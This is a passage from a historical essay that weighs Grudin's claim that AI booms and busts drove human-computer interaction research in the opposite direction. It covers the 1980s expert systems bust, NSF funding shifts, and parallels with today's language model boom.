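By the late 1980s Lisp ran well enough on cheaper computers, notably the Macintosh, that specialized Lisp machines no longer had a significant advantage. The companies that made them collapsed, and their customers were left with what Grudin calls "very expensive doorstops". In 2012 he compared the boom to a gold rush, in which the people who equip the prospectors make most of the money. The makers of Lisp machines were such suppliers, so the comparison holds only for the early years, before they collapsed.

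MCC lasted longer, but many of its members had invested heavily in mainframes, and when that business declined they found it easier to cut a consortium in Texas than their own staff. An executive at Honeywell, a founding member, complained that the company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing for it. MCC disbanded its large interface programme and began to take government contracts, which supplied almost 40 per cent of its budget by the mid-1990s. Its board voted to dissolve it in June 2000.

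### Whether interface research languished

Grudin's general rule, as he put it in 2009, is that "When AI was ascendant, HCI languished". But HCI does not seem to have declined in the early 1980s. Interface researchers formed SIGCHI in 1982, the year Japan's Fifth Generation project began. Its first conference, in December 1983, drew more than 1,000 people. Half of the 58 papers came from eight laboratories, including those at IBM, Bell Laboratories and Digital.

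Several of the groups behind this success had formed in the preceding AI winter, as Grudin could point out in reply, but that cannot explain what happened with the Macintosh. Apple launched it in 1984, and by mid-1985 it was selling so badly that the company was in trouble. Apple then quadrupled the machine's memory, and desktop publishing software gave people a reason to buy it.

Researchers had known the main ideas of the GUI for decades. In *Information Science and Human-Computer Interaction*, a related survey for information scientists, Grudin explains that ordinary computers did not have enough memory and processing power to spare for it until the mid-1980s. Near the height of the AI boom, the success of the Macintosh began to bring computer scientists into CHI, which psychologists had dominated until then. They included computer graphics specialists and some AI researchers. Computer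 science departments also began to offer HCI courses.

Even interface researchers were unsure that the GUI would succeed. Hollan, Edwin Hutchins and Don Norman wrote in 1986 that it was "too early to tell" how such interfaces would fare, and that expert users might well be slower with them than with typed commands. Hollan later headed MCC's interface lab, and his doubts make the MCC managers' preference for AI look less foolish than it does in hindsight.

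"Languished" can therefore mean only that interface research had a smaller share of the money and attention. The summary of the 2009 article uses the milder phrase "moving more slowly" to describe HCI when AI was in favour. This is plausible, since the main American AI conference drew 4,000 to 5,000 people a year from 1986 to 1988, several times the attendance at the first CHI conference. But Grudin's article gives no figure for spending on interface research, so readers cannot calculate its share from his evidence or tell whether it was falling.

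The competition between AI and interface research also varied from place to place. At MCC, the two drew on the same budget, while elsewhere they competed for government grants and graduate students. Companies that sold personal computers had their own reasons to fund interface research, however much DARPA spent on AI. CHI researchers did abandon some topics in these years, including text editing and the psychology of programming, but they did so because of the Macintosh, which also led Grudin to abandon his own work on command names.

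## The bust, and whether interface research gained from it

Grudin's strongest evidence that a winter came is attendance at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Between 4,000 and 5,000 people attended each year from 1986 to 1988. Attendance fell below 3,000 in 1990 and below 2,000 in 1991, then declined gradually to slightly under 1,000 by 2009. Grudin gives no source for these figures. He adds that support for AI graduate students and job-seekers dropped sharply through the 1990s, but gives no numbers. Enough AI professors had tenure to keep research alive, so the lack of support presumably hurt younger people most.

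The attendance figures probably make the damage to research look worse than it was. By 1984 the conference had begun to feel like a trade show, according to Communications of the ACM, so many of the people who later stayed away may have been selling or shopping for expert systems. Attendance was also at its lowest in 2009, when Grudin thought AI was doing well.

Other measures still point to a long slump. By 2010, writers in English mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, and the term "expert systems" had fallen out of use even faster. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the winter may have been mainly American and British.

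### Why the boom ended

At the 1984 AAAI conference, Drew McDermott described a worst case for AI that anticipated the bust. Introducing a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", he spoke of "deep unease" that excessive expectations would end in disaster. He imagined that within five years Strategic Computing, the Fifth Generation project and every start-up would fail, and large companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest. Researchers would then hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott called all this unlikely.

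Much of the prediction came true. DARPA abandoned its land vehicle at the end of 1987, and *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes proposals that avoided the term AI and offered "decision support" or "machine intelligence" instead. But not all the start-ups failed when predicted. Of the four best-known expert system companies, Carnegie Group lasted until a British firm bought it in 1998, and Inference lasted until its sale in 1999. Teknowledge operated until at least 2007, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019.

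Grudin's explanation, which is close to McDermott's, is that AI researchers promised too much, language products failed to sell, and DARPA lost patience. The 1984 warning supports this view because McDermott named the cause before the bust. But a deficit law caused DARPA's first large cuts, and companies had put more money into AI than DARPA had.

A column in Communications of the ACM gives a different reason for the companies' retreat, namely that most of them could not develop the skills needed to use and maintain expert systems. It compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that might not prove practical, reached the market through start-ups with ties to universities, and won their inventors Turing Awards. But the database companies thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.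 Excitement and a rush of start-ups therefore do not lead to a bust if customers can use the product.

Senator describes several problems with expert systems. They were brittle, meaning that their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. A program with rules only for blood infections might look for an infection in a patient with a broken leg. The systems could not learn, so whenever the world changed, someone had to collect new rules. Firms that sold expert-system shells without any knowledge in them found that customers wanted the knowledge included, since gathering it was the main expense.

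Even a system that worked might save little time, because it often handled only a small part of a professional's job. If diagnosis takes a tenth of a doctor's day, a perfect diagnostic program frees at most a tenth of the day. Rule processing remained in use in a more modest role, as a feature that Oracle and other database companies added to their products.

Hans Moravec thought the AI winter had begun long before the bust. Grudin quotes his remark that by 1990 "entire careers had passed in the frozen winter". Moravec included the well-funded 1980s in that winter because researchers were trying to build AI on workstations that were too weak for it. The speaker in a 2024 keynote published on Dreamsongs similarly recalled that AI researchers at the time of the Lighthill report all knew they needed far more powerful computers for "real AI".

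Weak hardware cannot explain why the bust came when it did, since computers were better in 1989 than ever before. Faster machines would not have made experts easier to interview either, but weak hardware may help explain why the interviews were needed. Senator describes large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as another way of capturing knowledge, which they learn from text on the internet instead of from hand-written rules. Learning this way takes computing power that nobody had in 1985.

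The cost of building and maintaining expert systems probably explains most of the bust, because companies had supplied most of the money. Grudin's explanation, overselling, best fits DARPA's later cuts, but it also helps explain why so many companies had bought systems they could not maintain.

### Did interface research gain?

Grudin claims that AI and HCI moved in opposite directions, and that AI's decline released resources on which HCI then thrived. If he is right, money, machines or people should have passed from AI to HCI. His three cases are the dip around 1960, the winter that began in the mid-1970s, and the 1990s.

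The first case includes a clear transfer from AI to interface research, though it involves one laboratory and one student. When early AI programs disappointed, the managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for new uses for two enormous government-funded computers. They gave access to a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, who used that access to build Sketchpad, a drawing program that Grudin credits with the first graphical user interface.

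Grudin's second case depends on an AI winter that, according to Communications of the ACM, never happened. Most histories agree with Grudin that it did. *A brief history of AI* (2021) attributes it to an American report of 1966, the Lighthill report of 1973 and DARPA's new insistence on timetables and deliverables. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) also says that funding for AI almost dried up. But histories that repeat the same story are not independent evidence for it. The 2021 account also describes the two reports as aimed mostly at neural networks, although the American one was about machine translation.

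Even if the winter was real, it is hard to see how it helped HCI. Grudin lists six influential HCI laboratories that formed during it. Four were corporate labs, at Xerox, IBM, Digital and Bell. A fifth, the Cambridge unit where he was a postdoc, received money from IBM and British Telecom, as he notes in the 2012 chapter. DARPA and the British government could not have freed up corporate money by cutting their own spending on AI. The companies had their own reason to hire psychologists, since they expected to sell computers to millions of people with no technical training.

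Grudin has more evidence for the 1990s. Many computer science departments added HCI to their core courses and hired HCI faculty, and the number of HCI graduate students grew as the number in AI fell. Some of this growth may well have come from people moving out of AI. Students who saw AI jobs disappearing in 1991 had a reason to choose HCI, and departments had less reason to hire in AI. Henry Lieberman, who had published in AI venues in the 1980s, began to publish at CHI. But Grudin says that few researchers worked in both fields, and he gives no figures for students or posts.

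The graphical user interface (GUI) explains the same growth at least as well. In 2009 Grudin wrote that HCI's arrival in computer science departments coincided with the AI winter. In 2012 he described it in a passage on the GUI's success, and dated the influx of computer scientists into CHI to the late 1980s, when attendance at the AAAI conference peaked. The GUI then spread further just as AI collapsed, because Microsoft's Windows 3.0 brought it into companies and government offices from 1990. The two causes are therefore hard to separate using evidence from the 1990s alone.

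Two other facts weaken the idea that HCI rose as AI fell. The model curriculum that the main American computing societies issued in 1991 included nine lecture hours on AI and robotics for every student, about the same as for HCI, according to Communications of the ACM. AI was therefore becoming a standard part of the degree alongside HCI, even as the field collapsed. SIGCHI's membership also peaked in 1992, early in HCI's supposed period of growth, although attendance at its conference kept rising until 2001. Membership and AAAI attendance are both crude measures of a field's health.

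The strongest evidence against the idea that interface research gained from the bust comes from Grudin himself. When DARPA withdrew, AI researchers looked for money elsewhere, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) redirected much of the budget of its Human Interaction Program to AI topics. An NSF manager had proudly described to him an increase for language research, which doubled an already large sum. DARPA had also dropped researchers in distributed AI, the study of groups of programs that work together. According to Grudin, these researchers quietly persuaded an NSF manager to give them a significant part of the budget for collaboration systems, which dismayed the associate director when it came out.

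The end of the AI boom cost interface researchers money at the NSF. The 2012 chapter adds that a committee reviewing the NSF's HCI grants in 2003 found that none of the grants in a random sample had gone to prominent CHI researchers. Grudin had a stake in this, because he had built software for groups and the collaboration money would have gone to people in his own line of work. He also gives no sums. But the story goes against his theory, so he had little reason to invent it.

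Grudin could reply that CHI relied mainly on industry support and so could grow without the NSF. That is probably true, but it would also mean that CHI could have grown without AI's decline.

Funding records could settle much of this. A historian would need to know how much DARPA, the NSF and the main corporate laboratories spent each year on AI and on interface research from about 1975 to 2005, along with numbers of doctorates and faculty appointments. The historian would have to sort the grants by what the researchers did, because the NSF paid for AI out of a programme named for human interaction.

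The years from 1985 to 1988 would best distinguish the two explanations, because Grudin's theory predicts that interface research was short of money then, while the GUI explanation predicts that it was growing. Both predict growth after 1990. If people and posts did move from AI to HCI, the departments that lost the most AI money should also have hired the most HCI faculty.

Some of the public records exist. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) lists the best-funded AI awards, including $21 million for a cognitive science centre at the University of Pennsylvania between 1991 and 2002. Another historian might count such a centre as psychology or linguistics, so much would depend on how awards were classified. Corporate spending, which mattered most to CHI, would be harder to find.

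The present AI boom is another test of the theory. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2026), in *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI*, use Grudin's seasonal terms and write that HCI "has been enduring a winter" while AI grows explosively. As evidence, they cite the declining impact of HCI papers, the spread of language models through HCI research, frustrated users and failed products such as Apple's Vision Pro headset. These problems may be real, but none of them shows that funding moved from HCI to AI.

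AI companies also have uses for interface researchers. *HCI for AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sets out a research programme for HCI in an age of highly capable AI, including interface design and evaluation methods. Grudin sums up the 2009 article on his site as a history of rivalry with "decent prospects for a future alliance", and this looks like such an alliance. It also looks a little like MCC, where interface researchers had plenty of work but AI projects determined much of what they worked on.

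### What exaggerated forecasts cost

Prominent AI researchers sometimes defended exaggerated forecasts by saying they attract students and money. Grudin replied in 2009 that such forecasts later harm the field. Researchers in neighbouring fields come to see them as unfair competition, disappointed sponsors may withdraw, and real achievements look insignificant next to a promise of genius machines that will solve the world's problems. His argument does not depend on AI's cycle of booms and busts.

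MCC refused modest interface proposals, which shows why researchers in neighbouring fields might resent it. Senator points to another cause of ill feeling, articles from the boom years implying that AI scientists were so scarce that they could choose among sponsors. He thinks this attitude probably put off many future sponsors.

The penalty was temporary, since AI recovered from each slump. It also fell on the wrong people, because students who had believed the forecasts could not find work, while most of the professors who had made them kept their jobs.

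The 1980s forecast that people would communicate with computers mainly through speech and ordinary language looks much better now than when Grudin wrote. The speech and language products of the 1980s failed, and in 2012 Grudin still expected such technology to remain of limited use at home and in the office, where people have a choice. He quoted a researcher whose military users refused any system that required them to speak to it.

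Conversation in ordinary language is now a main way people use computers. For most of computing's history, people had to learn the machine's language, through punched cards, typed commands and then menus, but language models have begun to reverse this, according to Schneier on Security's *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024). Axios' *Generative AI is also a revolution for computer interfaces* (2023) reported that in May 2023 Microsoft announced a Windows assistant that let people change settings by asking, without having to know their way around the control panels.

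The forecasters of the 1980s were therefore wrong more about the timing than the direction. But they were off by more than 30 years, and people used menus and pointing devices for most of that time.

J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who later directed DARPA's computing office, had seen this problem in 1960. An Air Force study expected intelligent machines in about 20 years. Licklider estimated that this left five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Work on interfaces was worth doing however long that period lasted.

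In *Human-Computer Integration*, Farooq and Grudin (2016) argued that this partnership had arrived, after 50 years instead of five. Their examples were modest, such as email software that ranks messages and a car that drives itself until it needs help. They believed that machines surpassing human intelligence had "receded ever further into the future".

ChatGPT appeared six years later. *ChatGPT and Chat History* (Grudin, 2023) compares it with earlier chatbots, drawing on a 2019 paper by Grudin and Jacques. One was M, an assistant that Facebook announced in 2015 to make purchases and book travel and restaurants. Staff completed the requests that the software could not handle, and Facebook hoped to automate those cases one by one. There were too many, and the company closed M in January 2018. A chatbot that Grudin's own team built that year also failed.

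He found the new systems impressive but "startlingly unreliable" in some areas, and he declined to predict what would become of them. In June 2025 he, Lewis and Glassman presented a research agenda for HCI and generative AI at HCIC, a meeting of HCI researchers.

In the 2023 article, Grudin also writes that for 55 years the government was AI's only source of revenue, so a winter followed whenever the government was disappointed. This cannot be right for the 1980s, because by his own figures companies paid for most of the boom. He is more convincing about the present. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised billions of dollars from outside investors, who may wait years for a profit.

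*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a later Communications of the ACM column in the same history series, draws a similar contrast. Twentieth-century AI was mostly academic, funded by government, and had few uses outside the laboratory, while today's AI is mostly commercial, funded by investors, and widely used.

Senator puts investment in the expert systems boom at around $1 billion in 1985. That is about $2 billion in 2009 dollars, so Grudin may have used the same estimate. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. If the two figures count the same kinds of spending, that is more than 80 times as much after inflation. By then 78 per cent of organisations were using AI for at least one purpose.

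Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, as it did for expert systems, or deflate slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do. It can also turn out to be justified, as the internet boom eventually was. For language models, he hopes for a slow deflation but does not rule out that the boom will prove justified. His first lesson from the 1980s, like Grudin's, is that researchers should be careful about what they claim.

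Careful claims may not keep investors happy. A column in Communications of the ACM predicts that they will be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype. Railways transformed the United States in the late nineteenth century, but European investors had paid for far too many of them. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its sales and profits are higher now, but it is no longer among the top 50. The column's doubts about what language models can do rest on tests of an early ChatGPT and are out of date, but its argument about investors does not depend on them.

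This complicates Grudin's warning, which is about forecasts that fail. A field can also lose its sponsors when a correct forecast comes true too late for them. The investors who backed language software in 1985 had the right idea about how people would one day use computers, but most of the products they funded failed decades before people used computers that way.
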